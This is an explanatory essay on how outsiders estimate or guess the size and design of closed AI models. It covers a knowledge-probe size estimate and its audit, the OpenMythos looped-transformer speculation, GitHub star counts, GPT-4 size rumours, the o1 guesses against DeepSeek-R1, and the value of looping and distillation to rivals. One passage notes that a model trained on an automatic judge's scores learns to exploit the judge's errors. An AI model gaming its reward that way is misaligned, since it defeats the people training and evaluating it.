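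The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. One of the easiest questions is what the capital of Norway is, and one of the hardest is which country the mountain Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Many of the hard questions are about little-known computer scientists. The model has to name the researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or colleague connected with them. In the first version of the paper, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, while naming only a researcher's field earned half a point. The model's score was its average over all seven levels.

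Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who audited that version, report that Li fitted this line to the scores of 89 open models:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

A model with a trillion parameters (1,000 billion) should score 0.147 × 3 + 0.132 = 0.573, and one ten times as large should score 0.147 more. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li ran the formula backwards:

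parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5's estimated size is 9.7 trillion parameters, which corresponds to a score of about 0.718. Because the score is in the exponent, small errors in it become large errors in size. If the score is off by 0.05, the estimate changes by a factor of 10^(0.05/0.147), or about 2.2, to either 4.4 trillion or 21 trillion parameters. The score changes by 0.05 if 70 of the 1,400 answers change from refusals to right answers, or if only 35 change from wrong to right.

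The estimate for GPT-5.5 also extends the line well beyond the largest open model Li used, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, a sixth of the estimate.

### The audit

The 9.7 trillion figure was already circulating on social media when Benjamin and Lawrence published *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They reran Li's code and found that it raised every negative score on a difficulty level to zero, although Li's paper said a model that gave many wrong answers could score below zero.

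This scoring floor mostly helped small models, which tend to guess when they don't know an answer. It raised the average score of models with under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, while models with over 500 billion rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. That made the fitted line much flatter, so the same difference in score implies a larger difference in size. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is estimated to be 4.8 times as large with the floor, compared with 2.3 times without it.

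The auditors also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as doubtful, almost all because of shared names. One question is about which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer is "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica have Cape Simpsons too. Of the 345 questions about researchers, 86 were about someone who shares a name with another researcher whose work is cited.

After Benjamin and Lawrence removed both the floor and the doubtful questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Its 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten, went from 3.2–29 trillion to 0.26–8.3 trillion.

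The corrections also changed the estimates for open models, whose true sizes are known. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, fell from 3.1 trillion, about three times the true size, to 0.68 trillion, about a third too low. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, rose from 424 billion to 760 billion. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size, barely changed. These estimates improved on the whole, but the fit across all the open models got worse, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815.

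Benjamin and Lawrence see the change in GPT-5.5's estimated size as evidence that the estimates are fragile, since reasonable scoring choices can move them more than sixfold. They do not think 1.5 trillion is the model's true size. They still consider the core idea sound, because across open models, knowledge of obscure facts rose steadily with size in every version of the analysis they tried, and newer models did not know more than older ones of the same size. Because Li had released the code and questions, the audit took them only about eight to ten hours each.

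### Li's revision

Li thanked the auditors in a revised version of the paper in July 2026 and changed the scoring. A wrong answer now counts the same as a refusal, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions and fitted a new line to 93 open models:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

GPT-5.5 scores 0.826 under these rules, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters and a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The new line is almost as sensitive as the old one, since an error of 0.05 in the score still changes the estimate by a factor of 2.1.

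The revision shows that, of the two problems in the audit, the floor affected the estimates much more than the ambiguous questions did. Li found that removing those questions changed the estimates for leading closed models by less than 5%. When Li went back to subtracting a point for each wrong answer, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 4.9 trillion parameters with the floor and 1.5 trillion without it.

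The table shows the three sets of estimates for some closed models, in trillions of parameters.

| Model | Li, first version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (thinking) | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Li now recommends the method only for rough sizes and relative rankings, but comparisons between models are not very stable either. GPT-5.5's estimated size is 2.4 times that of Claude Opus 4.7 in the first version, 1.3 times in the audit and 6.4 times in the revision.

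Much of this comes from how often each company's models refuse to answer. Under the new rules, a model that knows a fact but declines to state it gets the same score as one that has never seen it. With thinking turned off, Claude Opus versions 4.5 to 4.8 are estimated at 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li does not believe the models shrank, and points out that the later ones refuse far more often. Estimates for models that refuse often are therefore best read as lower bounds.

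Bringing back a penalty for wrong answers raises the size estimates of models that refuse to answer, relative to other models. With no penalty, the estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. If each wrong answer loses two points, they are 1.3 trillion and 1.5 trillion. Both settings fit the open models about equally well (R² of 0.91 and 0.92), so the fit to open models does not establish which setting is right for these two closed ones. Li chose no penalty because it leaves fewer settings that someone could adjust to get a desired answer, which is a good reason but does not make the estimates more accurate.

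Li also tested the revised method by leaving out each open model in turn, fitting the line to the others and predicting the size of the missing one. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The largest error was for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which the method estimated at about 490 billion parameters. These error rates are useful for models in the range Li tested, but less so for the largest closed models, because only a few of the open models had a trillion parameters or more.

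A second method with different sources of error would help check these estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates from price and speed that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, and says this could easily be off by a factor of two. Li's first version gave 720 billion. The revised formula gives about 390 billion for Li's reported score, which is within Epoch's margin. The closer agreement makes both estimates somewhat more believable, though OpenAI has not published the true figure.

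### What these methods cannot reach

Knowledge tests give a better estimate of how many weights a model stores than of how many it uses for each token. Li found that in open mixture-of-experts models, scores correlated more strongly with the total number of weights (R² = 0.67) than with the number used per token (R² = 0.41). A good estimate of the total would still leave the number used per token unknown.

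These methods also cannot yet show whether a model is looped. In principle, an outsider could check by comparing the model's response time with its memory use. Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, should take about as long to respond as an ordinary model with twice as many layers. But a twofold difference is too small to detect reliably when estimates of depth are off by about half and estimates of size can be off by a factor of three. A model that looped 16 times would be easier to spot, if the outsider knew enough about the hardware to interpret the timings.

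The training recipe is even harder to recover, and mostly shows up in these measurements as error. Li attributes the large error on Nemotron-70B to Nvidia's heavy use of human feedback in training, but nobody could have worked that out from the score alone.

Li found one clue about how companies train their models. When two models give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, they may share weights or an ancestor, because independently trained models rarely make identical mistakes. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on 89% of the questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made by further training. The figure was below 10% for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which suggests that OpenAI trained a new model or substantially changed the old one. The samples are small, and the two Claude models both missed only nine questions.

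Similar mistakes by models from different companies are harder to interpret. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer on 38% of the 21 questions they both got wrong. This could be a sign of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but Li says the sample is too small to rule out an innocent explanation. Even a clear match would suggest only that two models are related, and would not reveal the mixture of training data, the order of the training stages or the rewards the company used.

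## How a guess comes to be repeated as fact

Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to measure whether Claude Mythos is looped. Yet within weeks of the release of OpenMythos, websites were writing as if Kye Gomez had worked out how Anthropic built the model. The wording became more certain in small steps, the first of which are in Gomez's own README, the document that the code-hosting site GitHub shows on a repository's front page.

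### From "suspected" to "almost certainly"

After a disclaimer that the project rests on public research and speculation, Gomez cautiously introduces the main hypothesis, that Mythos "is suspected to be" a looped transformer. Gomez sounds more confident in the headings that follow, such as "Why This Explains Mythos" and one about the stability problem that includes "How It Was Likely Solved". Gomez later writes that Mythos "almost certainly" has some form of early stopping. The summary table near the end is titled "What Mythos Probably Is".

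Some of what Gomez tries to explain may not be true. The OpenMythos README uses looping to explain why Mythos "feels qualitatively different" on new kinds of questions and why its memory for facts can be inconsistent. It cites no source for either observation, and when Gomez wrote it in April, hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partner organisations could use the model.

The jump to "almost certainly" is also a mistake about probability. Early stopping, as Gomez describes it, is a way to exit a loop, so Mythos can't be more likely to have it than to have a loop. If the chance that Mythos loops were 18%, the illustrative figure from the GraphWalks calculation, and 95% of looped models at this scale stopped early, the chance that Mythos stops early would be about 17%.

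The whole design is even less likely to be right. The summary table has eleven rows, starting with looping. Suppose that, if Mythos is looped, each of the other ten rows has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and multiplying by the 18% chance of looping gives about 6%. The rows are not independent, and a few nearly follow from looping, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. But a reader who accepts each row as "probable" can easily end up believing a very unlikely combination.

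Gomez becomes more confident from the top of the README to the bottom, but not because new evidence came in. Three copies of the README differ in technical details, such as the method for adjusting the weights during training, yet make the same claims about Mythos.

The sources are also harder to check than they look. Gomez's reference list in OpenMythos links to a thread on X by Hayden Prairie, who worked on Parcae, and to a post by a user called davidad, for the idea of signalling to the layers which pass they are on. Both links end in the same post number, 2044453231913537927. X gives every post its own number, so at least one of the links must be wrong. This is an easy mistake to make when copying links, but it means readers can't rely on the list to find out who proposed what.

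### Headlines and a misattributed result

The first news reports were fairly careful. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) used "claims" in its headline, and Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) called the design a hypothesis.

Other sites dropped the caution. They are minor and no use as evidence about Mythos, but they show how the wording changed. The headline of BestHub's *OpenMythos* says that a 22-year-old "Recreates Claude Mythos", and the article says Gomez was able to "reverse-engineer" it without internal access or leaked documents. Reverse engineering means taking a product apart, or at least testing it, to learn how it works, and Gomez had no access to the product. The web address of an article on remio also contains "reverse-engineered", although the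 article itself describes a reconstruction of what the architecture might be. Trendshift's *kyegomez/OpenMythos* (2026), a page that tracks the repository's popularity, includes a June post from X saying that Anthropic had never released Mythos and "The open-source community built it anyway."

A result from Parcae, the method Gomez borrowed to keep the loop stable, went through a similar change. Prairie and colleagues found that a looped model with 770 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion, trained on the same data. In the README's section on Parcae, Gomez reports this as "roughly half the parameters", which slightly overstates the saving, since the looped model has 59% as many. Tech Newsday correctly described the result as research that the project cites.

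The result was then credited to OpenMythos. *OpenMythos*, a summary that the AI model Grok 4.1 Fast wrote for a small website, has the headline "770M RDT Matches 1.3B Transformer" (RDT stands for recurrent-depth transformer). The text below it credits Parcae, but anyone who reads only the headline will think the result came from OpenMythos. OpenClawEco had a similar headline. DEV Community's *OpenMythos Teardown* cited a news site, MarkTechPost, for the figure, which put one more source between the reader and the experiment.

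IndiaNIC's *OpenMythos Rebuilding Claude's AI Power with PyTorch* praises the OpenMythos project for the performance of "its 770 million parameter model", but no such model exists. The smallest of Gomez's seven sizes has a billion parameters, and the project included no trained weights for any of them. IndiaNIC then suggests technical innovations that might explain the nonexistent result, such as a more selective form of attention.

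This error matters more than an ordinary mix-up over credit because it supplies the kind of evidence that OpenMythos lacks. The README describes a possible design, whereas IndiaNIC tells readers that someone has built it and that it performs remarkably well. Even the correct version is not evidence about Anthropic's model.

### What the stars measure

OpenMythos also looked authoritative because it was popular. GitHub users bookmark a repository by starring it, and GitHub shows the total publicly. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source code, recorded three stars on 18 April, about two and a half hours after Gomez created the repository. According to BestHub, the repository gained nearly 7,000 stars in four days. Within weeks it had more than 10,000, based on counts from a post on X, Star History's *kyegomez/OpenMythos* (2026), Good First Issue's *kyegomez/OpenMythos* (2026) and Trendshift.

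| Date in 2026 | Stars |
|---|---|
| 18 April | 3 |
| 14 May | 12,900 |
| 23 June | 14,100 |
| 10 August | 14,800 |
| 5 November | 14,900 |

Most of this interest came in the first month. In the 61 days before 5 November the repository gained only 77 stars, just over one a day, even though looped transformers were more in the news than ever just after the report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped. People therefore seem to have starred the repository because of the excitement over Mythos more than any lasting interest in the design. As of 10 August, Gomez had not changed the code since 23 May.

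People may star a GitHub repository to find it again, to encourage its author, or because friends are talking about it. They can do so with one click, without running the code or reading past the first paragraph. A high star count is decent evidence that many people noticed a project. It would be evidence that the project is correct only if people tended to check it before starring it, or removed their stars when a check failed.

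Few people seem to have checked the project closely. One example in the README asks for a version with seven billion parameters, which is not among the seven sizes that Gomez lists, so anyone who runs the example as printed gets an error. All three copies of the README contain this mistake. Gomez calls the project "community-driven", but in November Trendshift still listed one contributor. About 3,500 users had made a fork, a personal copy they could modify, so some may have improved the code without sending their changes back.

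A repository's stars also help it gain more. GitHub lets users sort search results by star count, and its trending page promotes repositories that are gaining stars quickly. Suppose two repositories cover the same subject and 1,000 people a day search for it. If 80% open the first result, 20% open the second, and one visitor in twenty leaves a star, the first gains 40 stars a day and the second gains 10. After a month the first has gained 900 more stars than the second, even if the second is better. A newcomer may take that difference for the judgment of 900 people, though much of it would only reflect which repository was listed first when the month began.

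People can also buy stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2026), Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that starred a repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories within short periods, as hired accounts would. Because real newcomers can also look inactive, the researchers then kept only repositories with a marked spike in suspicious stars. This left about six million suspected fake stars on more than 18,000 repositories, many of which spread malware.

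The word "suspected" in their title is appropriate, since the researchers could not see who had paid for what. But GitHub later removed about 90% of the flagged repositories, a far higher share than it removes in general, which is good evidence that the method mostly found real abuse. The researchers also found that fake stars helped a repository attract real ones for less than two months, and hurt it after that.

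The study's data end before OpenMythos existed, and nothing suggests that anyone bought stars for it. Even real stars can mislead, because 14,900 people finding the idea interesting would not make Mythos any more likely to be looped.

### The Tree of Thoughts dispute

An earlier repository by Gomez had already shown how people can mistake a star count for authority. In May 2023 Shunyu Yao, then a doctoral student at Princeton, and colleagues published Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a language model propose several partial solutions to a problem, evaluate them, and continue from the best. Gomez published code under the same name and registered "tree-of-thoughts" on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python packages.

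In *PEP 541 Request*, Yao (2023) asked PyPI to transfer the name, complaining that Gomez's code appeared to be broken and that 2,500 people had starred the repository "in error" while it displayed figures from the paper. The researchers also warned readers in their own project, Princeton NLP's *Official Repo of Tree of Thoughts (ToT)*, that Gomez's version "CANNOT replicate paper results" and that Google and GitHub searches led to it by default because it had more stars. They asked readers to remove their stars from Gomez's version and star the official one.

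Gomez disputed this. In July 2023 Gomez asked Yao what definitive proof there was that the code did not work, and later claimed to have been the first to write any code. In September 2024 Gomez added that the package had existed before the paper's authors had any code, and that there was no copyright or trademark on the name. An undated copy of Gomez's *Tree of Thoughts* README contains a link to the authors' implementation, a thank-you to them by name, and an invitation to users to reproduce the paper's results "or even better".

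The dispute over the name ended without a ruling. A PyPI helper explained that the people handling such requests were not lawyers and that infringement complaints should go to another address, and the request was closed in April 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *princeton-nlp/tree-of-thought-llm* dates the official repository to 17 May 2023, but a repository can be created before it contains working code, so this does not establish who was first.

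The researchers' warning is much easier to test than anything in OpenMythos. They published the records of their experiments, including one on 100 arithmetic puzzles that involve making 24 from four numbers. Their original run solved 74% of the puzzles and a later run solved 69%, a difference small enough to be chance. Anyone could run Gomez's program on the same puzzles and compare the results. In the warning, the researchers refer to complaints from users but give no such score, so it is evidence of what the method's inventors believed about the code rather than a measurement of it.

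The warning was still on the official package's PyPI page in May 2026. That does not prove the authors still stand by it, because PyPI keeps the description that came with each release. The warning is missing from Ecosyste.ms's December 2024 copy of the GitHub front page, but that copy also leaves out other items from the top of the page. Princeton NLP also published a milder version, which said only that Gomez's repository was not the official implementation.

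The official repository eventually overtook Gomez's in stars. It had 4,895 in December 2024 and 5,843 according to SourcePulse's *tree-of-thought-llm by princeton-nlp*, while SourcePulse's *tree-of-thoughts by kyegomez* lists 4,539 for his. Star counts can therefore come to favor the official version, but in this case the inventors had their own code to offer and publicly asked people to switch. Anthropic has published no official version of Mythos that could rank above OpenMythos in search results.

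### Two rumours about the size of GPT-4

Repetition can make a number seem authoritative even when no code accompanies it. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Shortly before the model's release, people were sharing a chart on social media that showed GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. When asked about the chart in January 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "complete bullshit".

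A second figure appeared after the release, when the programmer George Hotz said in a June 2023 interview that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. A month later the research firm SemiAnalysis reported about 1.8 trillion, in a mixture of 16 experts. The two totals were nearly the same, but the accounts differed on how the parameters were divided. In March 2024 Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI uses, showed a slide about a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's best model had about 1.8 trillion parameters.

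Many people took Nvidia's slide as confirmation of the figure. Nvidia works closely with OpenAI and may well know the number, but it could also have used the best-known public estimate to illustrate what its new chips could do. The slide adds to the evidence only if Nvidia had its own information. Nvidia did not say where the figure came from, and OpenAI has never confirmed it.

Both numbers came from people who seemed to have some connection to OpenAI, and both spread widely. How often people repeated them gave no hint that Altman would reject the first and that the second would hold up much better. Simple arithmetic would have been more useful. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 trillion parameters takes up 200 terabytes, enough to fill 2,500 of the 80-gigabyte chips that were standard at the time. A model with 1.8 trillion would fit on 45. The second is expensive but feasible,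 while the first would have been absurdly expensive to offer to the public. This doesn't show that 1.8 trillion is right, because one trillion or three trillion would pass the same test.

An estimate can also keep circulating after it has been corrected. Li has roughly halved the first estimate for GPT-5.5, but posts that quote the old figure will still show it unless someone edits them.

### Was the label enough?

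OpenMythos can be partly defended on the grounds that Gomez called it speculation at the top of the page and isn't responsible for other people's headlines. The README credits the 770-million result to Parcae, so a careful reader would not think that Gomez had trained that model. According to TechBriefly, Gomez also considers the project useful whether or not Mythos is really looped, which is reasonable for code that lets people experiment with loops.

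The label was easily lost, though, because sites that list repositories usually copy the name and the one-line description but leave out the disclaimer. The description of OpenMythos includes the word "theoretical", but also calls it a "reconstruction of the Claude Mythos architecture", which can suggest that Gomez had parts of the original to work from. The disclaimer also covers the whole document at once, so it is lost when someone copies a single line containing "almost certainly". A label on each claim would be harder to lose. For example, "If Mythos is looped, it probably stops early on easy tokens" is only a few words longer and stays accurate when someone quotes it alone.

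Another defence is that code is easier to inspect than a vague rumour. Tech Newsday and OpenClawEco both say the hypothesis is specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong. Jokela was able to check the published code, but those checks did not test the claim about Anthropic's model, as the title of Jokela's post, *Architecture Verified, Mythology Intact*, suggests.

Falsifying that claim would require facts about Mythos, and Gomez does not name any observation that would count against it. Several of the predictions are also loose. Gomez predicts that Mythos has "some version" of early stopping and that its layers fall somewhere between fully shared and fully separate. OpenMythos supports two kinds of attention. If Anthropic disclosed that Mythos always runs its layers exactly twice, with no early stopping, supporters could say Gomez was right about the loop, and critics could say most of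 the design was wrong. Gomez could have prevented that argument by writing down in April which parts had to be correct for the guess to count as a success.

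## What a guess is worth to researchers and competitors

A guess about a closed model can be useful without being right. OpenMythos can teach a programmer how a looped transformer works even if Mythos is an ordinary transformer. It is less useful for testing what loops do to a model, because its weights are random and would score no better than chance. Researchers need trained weights for that, and several trained looped models are free to download. According to Raschka, one of these, the 3.5-billion-parameter model from Geiping and colleagues, mostly stops improving after about eight loops on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but benefits from more loops on school mathematics and programming.

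Guesses might also give researchers ideas worth trying. OpenAI's o1 is a good test of this, because outsiders published many guesses about it and a rival lab then published how it had built a similar model.

### The guesses about o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, meaning one that had learned to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI hid most of that text from users but said that o1 came from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It also said that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. The statement appears in *awesome-o1*, a bibliography of papers "presumed to be related" to the model.

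That left open what OpenAI rewarded, and how the model came up with good answers to reward. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, considered four possibilities:

- Guess and check: the model writes many solutions, a checker picks out the ones with correct answers, and the model trains on those.
- Process rewards: a second model scores each step of a solution, so that training can reward a good step even if the final answer is wrong.
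- Search: the model explores a tree of partial solutions and spends most of its effort on the promising branches, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess.
- Learning to correct: the model trains on solutions that contain a mistake and then fix it.

Other academics tried to build something similar. Qin and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, used tree search to explore different solutions to a problem, including wrong turns. A language model added comments explaining the mistakes, and the team trained a model on the whole path from first attempt to correct answer. With only 327 examples, this beat ordinary training on worked solutions by more than 8% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

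A month later, the project reported in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) that it had surpassed o1-preview through "simple distillation", or training on a stronger model's answers. The team did this, at least on the tests it chose, without finding out how OpenAI had trained o1-preview.

### What DeepSeek found

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) along with the model's weights. The first version, R1-Zero, used a very simple kind of reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and fixed rules checked whether the final answer was right and in the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

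advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right and earn 1 point each, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The method doesn't score individual steps or search a tree. The finished R1 added more training stages but kept this basic method.

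DeepSeek had tried both of the more elaborate approaches, process rewards and tree search, and listed them as failures. It dropped process rewards because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a model trained on an automatic judge's scores will learn to exploit the judge's errors. Tree search failed partly because there are too many branches. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, whereas a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. DeepSeek also found it hard to train the model meant to judge which branches were promising.

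This shows that a lab could get close to o1 without process rewards or tree search, but OpenAI may still have used them, since it had more computing power and might have made either approach work. The two models also performed differently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put R1 12.1 points behind o1 on a combined score in which the best model of the period gets 100. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), R1 came near human performance at discovering new elements by combining known ones, but it did worse than o1 and repeated failed combinations more often.

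R1 may not have been fully independent of OpenAI either. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies that DeepSeek had trained R1 and its base model, V3, partly on the outputs of American models. The advisory's list of those models can't all apply to the original R1, which was released in January 2025, because it includes the later models GPT-5 and Claude 3.7. The list does not include o1, but it does include older models such as GPT-4o. If DeepSeek did use those, some of R1's success may have come from OpenAI's models as well as from the simple recipe.

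An idea that failed at one lab may still be good. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a way of building tree search into reinforcement learning that improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model is small, but the result suggests that the people who guessed "tree search" had identified something worth trying, whether or not OpenAI used it.

### What the guesses contributed

One of the guesses, guess and check, is close to what DeepSeek did, since both reward only answers that a checker can confirm. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post about the four possibilities, proposed something even closer, which was ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward when the final answer passes a test. The post's author agreed that this was the most straightforward reading of OpenAI's statements, but doubted that OpenAI was being candid.

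But nobody outside OpenAI could tell which guess was the good one, so a lab still had to run the experiments. Suppose a team has four candidate designs, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. If the team tests them in random order, it finds the right one after 2.5 months on average. A perfectly reliable tip would cut that to one month, while a wrong tip that led the team to test the right design last would stretch it to four. A list of four equally plausible guesses saves no time unless the team had overlooked the right one.

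DeepSeek probably didn't need the list. It credited its interest in tree search to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which DeepMind had described years earlier. OpenAI itself likely helped more by revealing that a reasoning model was possible and that reinforcement learning was the way to build one. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something can be done, others put serious effort into doing it. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

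### The argument that guesses help competitors

People who worry that a published guess helps rivals catch up assume that the guess is right, that the design was not already public, that using the design brings a large gain, and that rivals already have almost everything else they need.

Whether the guess is right matters less to a competitor than whether the technique works. A lab that reads OpenMythos and wants a better model can test looping on small models of its own. If looping works, the lab benefits even if Mythos is an ordinary transformer, and if it doesn't, even a correct guess is no help. A correct guess would matter mainly as evidence that looping still helps in a very large model, which is expensive to test, but an unconfirmed guess provides almost no such evidence.

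The design was also already public, because Gomez assembled OpenMythos from published papers. ByteDance, a competitor of Anthropic, has released its own looped model and helped carry out the most careful measurement so far of how much looping helps.

### How much computing looping saves

Many studies of looping compare models that store the same number of weights. This gives the looped model an advantage, because it runs its layers more often and so does more computing. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, instead kept three things nearly equal: the computing per token, the total number of weights, and the size of the cache for earlier tokens.

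One of their ordinary models has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer runs instead of 12. To pay for the extra runs, the researchers made the model narrower. The computing in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so at a width of 1,056 the total comes to

(18/12) × (1,056/1,280)² ≈ 1.02

times the original. Narrower layers also hold fewer weights, so the researchers raised the number of experts from 192 to 288. In the end the looped model used 2.9% more computing per token than the ordinary one and had 0.4% more weights.

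In tests on small models, two passes worked best. Validation loss, the model's average error when predicting text it has not seen, was 1.945 without looping, 1.926 with two passes, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. More passes didn't help because each one required a narrower model. The team trained each version only once, so the order of three and four passes means little. Other researchers working with larger models also found two passes to be best, while OpenMythos allows between 16 and 64.

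The researchers then trained looped and ordinary models in four sizes, the largest with about 54 billion weights, and fitted a curve to each kind to estimate how much computing it needs to reach a given loss. At 10²⁰ training operations, the looped models needed 6.8% to 10.0% less computing than the ordinary ones, depending on how many of their experts they used at a time. At 10²¹ operations, they needed 14.7% to 18.0% less. The 95% intervals are wide, at 4% to 14% for the 6.8% figure and 8% to 28% for the 18.0% figure.

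The saving may understate the practical benefit. Across 22 language tasks, the looped model beat its ordinary counterpart in 83 of 96 comparisons, and the improvement was larger than the lower loss alone would predict.

The details of the design matter a great deal, though. Schwethelm and colleagues, whose work *SMELT* discusses, tested looping in models without experts, where they could not restore the weights lost to looping. They found that running a block of layers r times was worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. Two passes therefore gave the benefit of about 1.38 blocks for the computing of two, so the looped model did worse than an unlooped one using the same computing. A rival who heard only that "Mythos is looped" and built it the wrong way could end up with a worse model than before.

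### Converting the saving into time

Labs find ways to train models more cheaply every year, so a rival without looping could reach the same efficiency a little later by other means. If looping saves a fraction s of training computing, it makes training 1/(1 − s) times as efficient. If efficiency in general grows by a factor of g each year, looping is worth

ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g) years.

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates of around 3 or 4. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the cost of matching an already achieved level of ability falls. That is the relevant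 rate for a lab that is behind, but MIRI's figure is far above most others.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Value of a 6.8% saving | Value of an 18% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 37 days | 105 days |
| 3× | 23 days | 66 days |
| 10× | 11 days | 31 days |
| 60× | 6 days | 18 days |

At a threefold yearly gain, looping is worth between three weeks and a little over two months of progress. By comparison, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

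The biggest uncertainty is scale. The largest training run in the *SMELT* study used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, while Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, nearly 20,000 times as many. The saving grew with the budget. At 10²² operations, the fitted curves predict a saving of about 20% to 24%, but the intervals around those predictions run from 0% to 51%. A 24% saving would be worth about three months at the threefold rate, and a 51% saving nearly eight. *SMELT* says that predicting the saving at much larger budgets would require training runs of that size.

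Kahn (2026) gave a much higher figure in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, writing that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. At the threefold rate, that saving would be worth about eight months to two years. Kahn attributes the figure to unnamed "studies".

The figure may refer to weights. Running all the layers twice instead of adding new ones saves 50% of the memory needed for layer weights, and running them ten times saves 90%, but these are not savings in computing. Kahn was also writing mostly about the cost of answering prompts, whereas the *SMELT* figures are for training. But the *SMELT* comparison doesn't support a large saving in answering prompts either, because the researchers designed the looped models to use about as much computing per token as the ordinary ones.

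### What else a rival would need

A rival that learned the whole design of a leading model would still have to train it. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's models already loop and save 18% of their computing that way, its tenfold advantage is effectively 12.2-fold, and a rival that copied the idea would bring it back down to ten. The rival may gain less than that, because looping saved more at larger budgets in the *SMELT* study.

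Ho points out that even a lab that understood a new model's innovations on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If copying ideas were enough, they could presumably skip many of those experiments.

### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, helps a lab that is behind more than looping does, and the lab doesn't have to know how the stronger model works. Ho's "weak" guess is that distillation lets such a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing. If "several" means three, that equals a year of progress at the threefold yearly rate, compared with at most about two months for looping.

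A fairly modest amount of text, about four billion tokens, was enough to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. A student model can come close to its teacher, but not if it is far smaller. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

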